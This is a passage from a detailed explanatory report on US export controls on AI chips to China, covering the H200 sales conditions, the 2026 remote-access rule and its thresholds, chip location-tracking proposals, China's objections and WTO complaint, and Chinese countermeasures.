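| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | About 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

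The H100 is within these limits, though some commentators have put it above them. It has the same TPP as the H200 and slower memory, so any pair of limits that admits the H200 also admits the H100. The commentators may have used the H100's "sparse" speed, which would double its TPP. The same error would exclude the H200, which BIS names as its main example.

The MI325X is the closest to the limits, with a TPP only 81 points below the maximum of 21,000. BIS gives it as its other example, and probably chose 21,000 so that it would qualify.

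BIS said the rule aimed to preserve American leadership in AI. It didn't mention Huawei or CUDA, so the argument about dependence comes from what officials and Nvidia have said elsewhere.

### The conditions on a sale

A chip below both limits still faces a presumption of denial unless the exporter certifies that it meets a list of conditions. BIS can refuse even an application that meets all of them.

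The chips must leave from the United States, which lets an American laboratory test them first and lets the government collect its 25% at the port.

The buyer has to be in China or Macau. Alibaba can seek case-by-case review for a data center in Hangzhou, but an application for its data center in Singapore faces a presumption of denial. The distinction is odd if the purpose is to keep Chinese companies on American software, which they could use just as well in Singapore. The rule also means the chips have to go where the Chinese government can stop them at the border.

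Sales to China and Macau can't exceed half of American sales of the same chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security measures both in aggregate TPP, counting American sales from the chip's launch until the date of the application. Suppose Nvidia has sold 1 million H200s for use in the United States. Their aggregate TPP would be about 15.8 billion, so Nvidia could sell China up to 500,000 H200s, with an aggregate TPP of about 7.9 billion. Selling more Blackwell chips at home doesn't raise the allowance for the H200. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, has no American sales, so it has no allowance.

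The exporter must also show that its Chinese sales won't delay any American order, including orders for its newer chips, or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Read strictly, this condition is hard to meet, because TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips with the same generation of manufacturing technology. While Blackwell is in short supply, a new batch of H200s may take up capacity that American customers want. Selling chips already in stock avoids this problem. The condition on factory capacity covers foundries, which make processors, but BIS didn't mention the factories that make high-bandwidth memory, which ABC News reports is also scarce.

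A laboratory must check every shipment, but it can test a sample of the chips. It confirms the TPP, memory bandwidth, amount of memory in the package and speed of the connections to other chips. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and the exporter must then find another before using the case-by-case policy again.

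The remaining conditions concern the customer. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for a military user, a weapons program or an organization on the Entity List, and that no such party will use them remotely. The exporter also describes the data center's physical security and its procedures for screening customers. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter gives BIS a list of the intended remote users that are located, or have parent companies, in China or any of seven other countries.

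Supporters of a fixed ceiling had warned that a civilian company could train a model and hand a copy to the army, and BIS tried to address this too. A buyer that rents out computing power must promise not to transfer a model's weights (the numbers set during training) to anyone not named in the license, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes the weights of many of its models. If publication counts as a transfer, Alibaba would need permission from BIS to publish a model it had trained on these chips. BIS would probably struggle to detect a copy handed over privately.

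In early 2026, the Commerce Department sent Nvidia its proposed conditions for the sales, and Nvidia asked two of the buyers, Alibaba and TikTok's owner ByteDance, for their views. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, passed their views on to US agencies in a call, according to a congressional summary of his testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It isn't clear whether the department changed anything as a result. The department said that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with license applicants.

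### A higher limit that doesn't rise by itself

The January rule raised the performance level at which BIS is likely to refuse chip exports to China, but BIS set no schedule for raising it again. When Trump announced the decision, the H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips. By November 2026, Rubin was on the market and the H200 was two generations behind, but the limit was still 21,000. The limit will gradually become another fixed ceiling if BIS doesn't raise it.

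The number of H200s that Nvidia can send to China also tends to stop growing, because it depends on the number sold in the United States, which will level off as American buyers move to newer chips. BIS would have to allow exports of a newer chip to keep the trade going. The rule's introduction even limits the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, although the new regulatory text doesn't repeat this condition.

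For now, the gap is much smaller than under the old TPP ceiling of 4,800. A Chinese company needs about 3,400 H200s to match the total TPP of 1,000 B300s, but it would need 11,250 chips at the old ceiling.

### What became of the H200 sales

In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed that the US administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Khaleej Times. The government approved 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the H200.

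Hardly any of the chips arrived at first. Kessler told Congress on July 14, 2026, that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

The Chinese government was the main obstacle because it didn't want its companies to rely more heavily on American technology. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities of H200s to train models but should favor Chinese chips for running them. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a report by The Information that the total might come to fewer than 200,000. In August, Nvidia disclosed to US regulators that China was restricting sales of some H200 products.

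Unnamed people told Reuters that by November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The first figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, about 2% of its revenue. The Hopper generation includes the H200, but Nvidia didn't say how much of the total came from that chip. Even if all of it did, and Nvidia had counted the whole estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips as sold that quarter, the price would have been only $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Kessler's testimony suggests that few of the chips had reached Hong Kong before the quarter began. Nvidia may still have owned most of them, or the estimate may be too high.

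On November 17, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason. Jensen Huang had resigned five days earlier, and the board reinstated him on November 23 (Orton, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, 2026). The day before the halt, the government had announced new controls on data centers abroad. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026).

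The halt was Nvidia's decision, and the January rule remained in force. Bessent said on November 20 that he didn't expect the policy to change, according to International Business Times Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Huang continued to argue for sales in a statement to a House panel on December 1, but he accepted that not every sale should be allowed, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Tells House Panel* (2026).

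### What Beijing's refusal means for the argument

Too few chips reached Chinese data centers to show whether American sales would hold Huawei back. A company that receives 10,000 H200s late in the year still has to get most of its computing power elsewhere, and a few months is too short for software habits to change.

Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that the export rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion, CNA reported. These orders fit Huang's claim that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia when they have the choice. The high prices also support his opponents' argument, because companies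 rarely pay triple for something they can easily replace, and a ban does the most damage when there is no good substitute.

The plan is weak because it needs Beijing's cooperation. Lutnick had said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology, so Chinese officials could conclude that the sales were meant to make China dependent. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said within days of the H200 announcement that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. If so, the two governments largely agreed that Chinese dependence would benefit the United States.

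The terms Beijing reportedly offered its companies are worse for the United States than a refusal to let them buy H200s. If China imports just enough H200s to train its best models but runs those models on Chinese chips, it gets much of the benefit of American hardware while Huawei keeps a large and growing market. The January rule can't prevent this, because BIS can limit how many chips China buys but can't make it buy more.

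The military risk that worries supporters of a fixed ceiling has hardly been tested either, because most of the chips never reached a data center. If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong and Beijing lets them all in, China would gain the computing power of about 176,000 B300s, measured by TPP.

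## The case for controlling who uses the computing power

A Chinese company can use H200s without importing them. It can rent the chips in a Malaysian data center, send its data there over the internet and download the finished model. Until November 2026, many companies believed that US rules allowed this.

Some officials and members of Congress think the rules should depend on who uses the chips and how much computing power that user gets in total, rather than on the performance of each chip. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican in the House, told Congress that "physical export controls" didn't cover remote access, which gave China "a real tool to sidestep" them, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

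The performance density limit makes pooling slower chips more expensive, but it doesn't cap the total computing power a buyer can pool. For example, 50,000 chips with a TPP of 2,300 each have as much total TPP as about 7,300 H100s, and they stay out of both tiers of 3A090 if each chip has enough silicon area.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to limit total exports of computing power with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on January 15, in the administration's last week in office. The rule required a license for AI chips going anywhere in the world but relaxed the requirement for some countries. Eighteen close allies could buy nearly as many chips as they liked. Countries under a US arms embargo were still refused. All other countries, including India, Poland, Israel and Singapore, got allowances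 measured in aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved.

| Allowance outside the close allies | Aggregate TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All other ordinary sales to one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One approved data center company in one country, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

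Small orders needed no license, but the seller had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, equal to about 202 H100s, according to JD Supra. Large cloud companies from the United States and its close allies could get a general authorization to build abroad. In return, they had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power inside that group of countries, according to the rule's text on CustomsMobile.

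Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which left companies unsure whether the parts that repeated older guidance still applied.

### What triggers a license under section 744.24

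The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) replaced and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule when it took effect on November 19, 2026. It limits only the computing power available to companies from certain countries. An Indian data center with 10,000 H100s and no Chinese customers would have far exceeded the Diffusion Rule's small-order allowance, but the new limit doesn't affect it.

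In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its remote-access rule, unusually, as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just faulted the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

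Under the new section 744.24, a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data center outside the United States that provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. No license exceptions apply.

The license requirement continues after delivery. If a Finnish data center bought its chips lawfully and later starts renting more than 12 million TPP of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, and the data center needs a license. It needs one even if it bought the chips secondhand and had no part in importing them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that American ownership doesn't remove the requirement either.

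BIS reviews these applications case by case but hasn't said which factors it will consider. The policy is still more lenient than the one for sales. Alibaba faces a presumption of denial if it wants to buy H200s for its data center in Singapore. But if a Singaporean company wants to rent H200s to Alibaba, BIS reviews the application case by case, at least when Alibaba isn't the data center's main user.

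### How much hardware 12 million TPP is

National Law Review converted the limit into hardware. Each figure in the last column is the smallest number of units that exceeds it.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
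| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The 758 H100s are a small part of a modern data center. They fit in 95 servers, which draw roughly a megawatt before cooling. In guidance from May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

A company renting 757 H100s, just under the limit, could still train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. The 757 H100s could do the same amount of work in about five months. A much larger run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule began to control a model's weights, would take them more than ten years, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of their peak speed.

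TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays under it, while one that rents 800 for a week goes over it, even though the first gets about 45 times as much computing.

Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between sites. BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as one, even if their only link is digital. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Finland and 400 in Sweden and runs them as a single pool, the total is 800, and the operator needs a license.

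The rule is less clear about separate customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building, the operator may or may not have to count all 800 chips together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). BIS refers to computing power for "companies" in one part of its introduction and for "an entity" in another. A cautious operator will combine the customers' chips. If BIS doesn't require that, one data center could serve ten Chinese companies with 757 H100s each.

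The rule addresses renting much better than pooling, because only chips and equipment that BIS already controls as AI hardware count toward the 12 million TPP limit. A data center outside China could rent the entire pool of 50,000 slower chips described earlier to a Chinese company without a license under this section, even though the pool's total TPP is almost ten times the limit.

### Whose use counts

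The limit uses the same headquarters test as the 2023 rule, so it also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Group D:5 has more than 20 members, from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Few of them have companies that rent computing power on this scale, so the limit mostly affects Chinese companies.

BIS also counts some indirect use. A data center can need a license if its customer is a Japanese company that trains or helps train a model for a Chinese company, or provides a finished model to one. Read literally, the last condition could cover a European AI company that rents 1,000 H100s to run its chatbot and has a Chinese-owned carmaker among its subscribers. BIS may not have meant this, but the preamble doesn't set a minimum for how much of the customer's business has to involve the Chinese company.

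### What a seller has to find out

A chip seller is expected to obtain the results of a data center's checks on its customers, including who owns them, and to be able to give those results to BIS. BIS included ownership so that companies couldn't escape the rule through restructurings or spinoffs.

Knowing who owns a customer doesn't settle how to treat it. A customer headquartered in Singapore, with a Chinese investor holding 30% of its shares, isn't clearly a Chinese company under the headquarters test. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership, in which case the investor's voting rights and board seats would also matter.

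If the data center won't or can't answer, that is "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'". The seller can still overcome this presumption with other evidence before shipping.

A seller that ships without a license must also tell the recipient in writing that switching to a restricted use later requires BIS's approval. The usual allowance for small amounts of American content doesn't apply.

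### Recommender systems and the February deadline

Section 744.24 doesn't require a license if the data center provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media site or suggests products in an online shop. BIS exempts these systems because, in its view, they don't pose the same security threat. The system must only rank, filter or suggest, and it can't generate any text, images, audio, video or software. The supplier has to report the customer's identity, the amount of computing power and the checks it carried out.

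The exemption depends on how the chips are used, which is hard to see from outside. The same H100s can rank videos during the day and train a chatbot at night. If ByteDance rented 5,000 of them for TikTok's feed, the operator would have to know that ByteDance never used them for anything else. Katten also found a contradiction in BIS's documents. The regulation exempts recommender systems, but a passage in the preamble gives data centers that serve these systems 90 days before they need a license.

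The 90 days come from the transition for existing customers. A data center that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from Macau or D:5 countries must have a license, not just a pending application, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS didn't define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to read it as more than 12 million TPP. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS also didn't explain what happens to a data center that applies in time and hears nothing.

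Chips already on their way when the rule appeared had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

### The new license destinations

The second part of the rule concerns smuggling more than renting. Exporters now need a license to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that someone will pass them on. A supplier needs a license even to sell a Thai bank 16 B200s for its own fraud detection, an order far below 12 million TPP. Including these five, exports to about 45 countries now require a license.

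BIS decides these applications case by case. It considers how well the country's own export controls work and how much its government cooperates with American investigators. Singapore is therefore worse off than Kazakhstan, whose civilian companies get a presumption of approval.

American companies' data centers in the five countries are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports. Each report must identify every party and its ultimate parent, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). One of these data centers would still need a license under section 744.24 to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company.

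The United Arab Emirates gets better terms under a separate rule from July 2026. Most shipments there need a license, with a presumption of approval. A shipment needs no license if BIS has put the recipient and every user on a list of approved organizations.

The commerce secretary can add more countries. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the export control system.

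### Conditions on chip factories

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent enough AI chips might design its own and have a foreign factory make them. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required factories to presume that any processor made with an advanced process was an AI chip in the upper tier of 3A090.

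A factory could overcome the presumption if the designer was on BIS's "approved" list or met the conditions to be "authorized". It could also overcome it if the factory or an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). A factory could therefore overcome the presumption for a phone chip from an unknown designer if the chip's transistor count was confirmed to be below that limit.

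The November rule removes the transistor-count route for designers that are in D:1, D:4 or D:5 countries or the five new destinations, or have an ultimate parent there. These designers now have to be approved or authorized, even if their chips are small. The rule also requires a worldwide license for certain AI chips if the designer is neither approved nor authorized.

Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption in Israel, which has a large chip design industry. Israeli designers can't qualify as authorized, because that status is open only to companies headquartered in certain allied countries or Taiwan. They have to get on the approved list instead.

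### Whether renting was already restricted

BIS also announced that some renting had been illegal for years. The October 2023 headquarters test in Section 744.23 applies to AI chips exported "for an entity" based in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS now reads "for" as "on behalf of", so an exporter needed a license if a Chinese company was the real purchaser, or if it was the sole or main remote user, with more than 50% of the data center's computing power. BIS advised companies that had violated this requirement to report themselves.

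BIS reads the older control as depending on the customer's share of the data center, while section 744.24 depends on the amount. The table shows how each rule applies to a data center that rents H100s to one Chinese company.

| H100s in the data center | Rented to the Chinese company | Share | TPP rented | Older control | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 500 | 83% | 7.9 million | Applies | Does not apply |
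| 2,000 | 500 | 25% | 7.9 million | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 47.5 million | Does not apply | Applies |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% | 95.0 million | Applies | Applies |

Lawyers strongly dispute that this was always the law. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data center deals "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them as a surprise to much of the industry. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider doesn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user.

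BIS's later conduct also fits poorly with its new reading. In the introduction to the 2023 rule, it wrote that it was concerned about China renting computing power and was still considering how to respond, which would be odd if it had just restricted such rentals. WilmerHale adds that BIS supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because BIS thought it needed a change in the law.

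BIS does have an argument, because the 2009 opinion was about renting out computing power, while section 744.23 is about shipping the chips. If a supplier sends 5,000 chips to a building that exists to serve one Chinese tenant, it is reasonable to say the chips are for the tenant. But the 50% test doesn't appear in the 2023 regulation, and a company could hardly have guessed it. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges should not defer to an agency's new reading of its own rule when that reading would create "unfair surprise". BIS would probably struggle to punish a company for a 2024 deal based on the new reading alone.

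WilmerHale also doubts BIS's authority for parts of the new rule. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. When a data center gives a new customer a password, no chip changes hands, so a court might not consider this a transfer.

### Bills on remote access and chip location

Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would remove most of that doubt by adding remote access to the activities that BIS can control. The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate hadn't acted on it more than ten months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

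Nvidia has warned customers that the bill could expose them to legal risk. It has also begun requiring its partners to keep 51% of their services for non-Chinese clients. This requirement closely matches BIS's reading of the older control, but it isn't enough to comply with the new one. A partner with 10,000 H100s could give Chinese clients 49% of them and reach more than six times the 12 million limit.

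Other bills would require location tracking for chips. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require AI chips to have a way to verify their location before they could be exported, and exporters would have to tell BIS if a chip turned up somewhere else. Chip tracking was still only a proposal in the Senate in November 2026.

One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light, which is about 300 kilometers per millisecond. A trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal's round trip was at most 3,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of Singapore and can't be in Guangzhou, which is about 2,600 kilometers away. A smuggler can slow the reply down, which makes the chip look farther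 away, but can't speed it up. The method fails if someone extracts the key and answers from a cheap computer in Malaysia while the chip works in Guangzhou.

Nvidia objected in 2025 to building kill switches and back doors into its chips, and Chinese regulators questioned the company that summer about suspected back doors in the H20. By late 2026, though, Nvidia was requiring official partners to join its tracking system, Fleet Intelligence. Location checks would help find smuggled chips, but they wouldn't reveal a forbidden rental, because the rented chip is where its owner said it would be.

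### Objections to following the user

The rule requires private companies to do a lot of investigating. A server maker in Taiwan has to judge how well a data center in Brazil checks who owns its customers, and the data center may have to find out what those customers do for their own clients. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that existing contracts may not give anyone the right to ask. Katten advises lenders to examine the customer lists of data centers they finance, because a lost customer or a blocked chip order could affect repayment. Companies also have fewer chances to get guidance because the Commerce Department has been focusing more on enforcement and engaging less with industry, as Powers (2026) observed in *Mind the Gap* a week before the rule appeared.

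These burdens fall on honest companies first. A data center that wants to hide a Chinese customer can name a Singaporean reseller instead, and a seller on another continent has few ways to check. The presumption of knowledge makes it harder to sell chips without asking questions, but it doesn't ensure that buyers answer truthfully.

Allied governments object that the new rule, though much narrower than the Diffusion Rule, still lets an American agency decide whether a German company may rent out chips it owns, in Germany, to a customer that German law allows it to serve. The threat of import restrictions makes this harder to accept. China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", and some of the affected governments may privately agree. Malaysia, however, had already moved toward closer supervision. Its trade minister announced in November that data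 centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The hardest gap to defend is inside the United States. National Law Review points out that chips in an American data center have never been exported, so section 744.24 doesn't apply to them. A data center in Finland needs a license to rent 758 H100s to a Chinese company, but one in Virginia can rent 10,000 to the same company without a license under that section. BIS warned American cloud companies in May 2025 that they may need a license if they know a Chinese customer will use a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. No similar limit applies to ordinary commercial training.

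The difference makes some sense for enforcement, because American investigators can demand records from a company in Virginia and a court can order it to cut off a customer. But BIS justified the rule by citing what Chinese companies could do with a trained model, and a model is just as useful to them whether it was trained in Virginia or Finland.

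## The case against the limits

People who favor a fixed ceiling, sales of older chips or controls on users all accept that the United States should limit China's computing power. Others would end the AI chip limits, or cut them back to something like the arrangement of 2003, when BIS removed the license requirement on ordinary processors for civilian buyers but kept it for military buyers. The Chinese government says the limits are an attack on its economy. American and allied critics mostly agree that China's armed forces shouldn't get help, but they think the limits hurt the countries that set them.

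### Beijing's charge

China's Ministry of Commerce has used much the same words for years. In September 2025, after BIS added more Chinese organizations to the Entity List, the ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls". It repeated the charge on November 17, 2026, the day after BIS released the remote-access rule. On December 1 it called that rule an attempt to suppress China's AI development, according to *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

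The case against the limits has a good deal of support. A hospital in Hangzhou that wants B200s to read X-rays faces the same presumption of denial as a missile institute. American officials have also described their aims in commercial terms, as when Howard Lutnick spoke of getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry also objects to "long-arm jurisdiction". The phrase means that Washington tells a Malaysian company which Chinese customers it may serve.

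Defenders answer that a civilian company can hand a trained model to the army, so a limit on military buyers alone would fail. They can also point out that the November rule exempts recommender systems, which are central to ByteDance's business, and that civilian companies in China can still buy ordinary processors of any speed. A government that wanted to damage the Chinese economy in general would be unlikely to allow either. But these exemptions don't show that the motive is purely military, since BIS says it wants to preserve American leadership in AI. The two governments are unlikely to settle with evidence whether that lead is a legitimate security interest, because it is a question of principle.

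China's own rules weaken its objection. On November 30, it announced export controls on legged robots, including any that weigh at least 80 kilograms with batteries or can move at 20 kilometers an hour. The ministry said such robots had military uses and that controlling them was consistent with international practice, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026). TPP works the same way, using a performance figure as a proxy for military value. China has also used long-arm rules. Its December 2024 ban on selling certain minerals to the United States forbade resale through third countries, according to WilmerHale's *China Imposes Series Of Measures To Counter US Export Restrictions* (2025).

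The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers, disputes Beijing's claim to be defending free trade. SIA (2025) told the US Trade Representative that every level of Chinese government imposes domestic chip requirements and favors local suppliers in its own purchasing. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports also conflict with that claim, but China's trade barriers do not make the American limits lawful.

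Chinese scholars also say that politics drove the November rule. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University called it hasty and blamed domestic pressure and rivalry between departments. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, partly agrees. He said the scandal around Jensen Huang had driven the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. But BIS released the 132-page rule four days after Huang resigned. Officials had very probably written most of it already, so the scandal explains its timing better than its content.

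### The complaint at the World Trade Organization

On December 12, 2022, two months after the first AI chip rule, China opened a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). It cited several treaties, according to the US Trade Representative's page *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*. The most important is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The last column below gives an example of how the American rules might conflict with each provision.

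| GATT provision | What it requires | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Article I:1 | Give every member the best terms given to any country | A buyer in China needs a license and a buyer in Germany doesn't |
| Article XI:1 | Don't restrict exports through bans, quotas or licenses | A presumption of denial works much like a ban |
| Article X:1 and X:3 | Publish trade rules promptly and apply them evenly | BIS can impose a license requirement on one company by letter |

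The American defense rests on Article XXI, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The situations the article lists include trade in goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and wartime or another "emergency in international relations".

The United States holds that each country judges matters of national security for itself. TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022) reported that a spokesperson for the US Trade Representative said the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security. WTO panels have rejected that view in other cases, as Hong Kong pointed out at a 2024 meeting, according to Trade Law Daily's *WTO Establishes Dispute Panel in China-US IRA Dispute* (2024).

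If a panel did examine the two sets of limits, it would probably treat them differently. The 5-gigaflop rule restricts goods for military users and easily fits the exception. The AI chip ceiling also blocks sales to civilian buyers such as the Hangzhou hospital, so the United States would have to show that such sales indirectly supply the army, or that relations with China amount to an emergency. Panels have expected a serious crisis before accepting that there is an emergency, and that is hard to show during a trade truce with regular summits.

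No WTO panel has considered the question. WTO rules let a complainant request a panel after 60 days of talks, so China could have requested one from February 2023. USTR lists the case as pending, and its latest entries are replies from that month to Taiwan and Russia, which had asked to join the talks. China may see little to gain from a panel, because the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019, after Washington blocked appointments to it. The United States could therefore stop a ruling against it from taking effect by appealing, so the case mainly puts China's objection on record.

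### What China has done in return

The ministry said in its November 17 statement that China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. By early December, it had announced no countermeasures that it described as a response to the remote-access rule.

China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for chip controls, and suspended the ban a year later as part of the truce between the two presidents. It could have resumed the ban simply by letting the suspension expire on November 27, 2026. Three days before that date, it extended the suspension to January 27, The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reported. China produces 99% of the world's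 primary low-purity gallium, which chipmakers need. A separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users, which closely mirrors section 744.17, stayed in force.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, described China's restraint as "having some patience" while Washington decided, in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). China says the November rule broke an understanding between the presidents. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology limits and China kept exporting minerals. American officials complained that rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly. Because the bargain was never written down, neither side can prove that the other broke it first.

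China's controls on humanoid robot exports are a kind of retaliation, but The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) links them to American restrictions on robots.

China's more lasting response is a pair of decrees, issued by its cabinet in April 2026, under which it could punish companies for obeying foreign export controls. Once Chinese authorities identify a foreign measure as improper, they can freeze the assets of a company that carries it out, and Chinese customers can sue for their losses, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026).

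Suppose a Singaporean data center company with an office in Shanghai rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese customer. Section 744.24 requires the company to get a license or reduce the rental to 757 chips. If it cuts the customer off and China has listed the rule as improper, the customer can sue it in Shanghai. Even checking who the customer is could cause trouble. BIS expects chip sellers to have records of who owns a data center's customers, but according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), one of the decrees restricts foreign entities from collecting supply chain information in China.

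So far the danger is mostly potential. China's first blocking order, in May 2026, concerned American sanctions on five refiners over Iranian oil. But The Straits Times' *US warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* reports that on November 30 the US government warned companies of a "significant deterioration" in China's business climate, partly because of the decrees.

### Sales that go to a rival

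American critics make an older argument that if one country refuses to sell something others also make, the buyer gets it elsewhere and the seller loses the money. Congress accepted this in the Export Control Reform Act, which states that controls work best when countries apply them together, and that unilateral controls are generally less effective for items widely available abroad.

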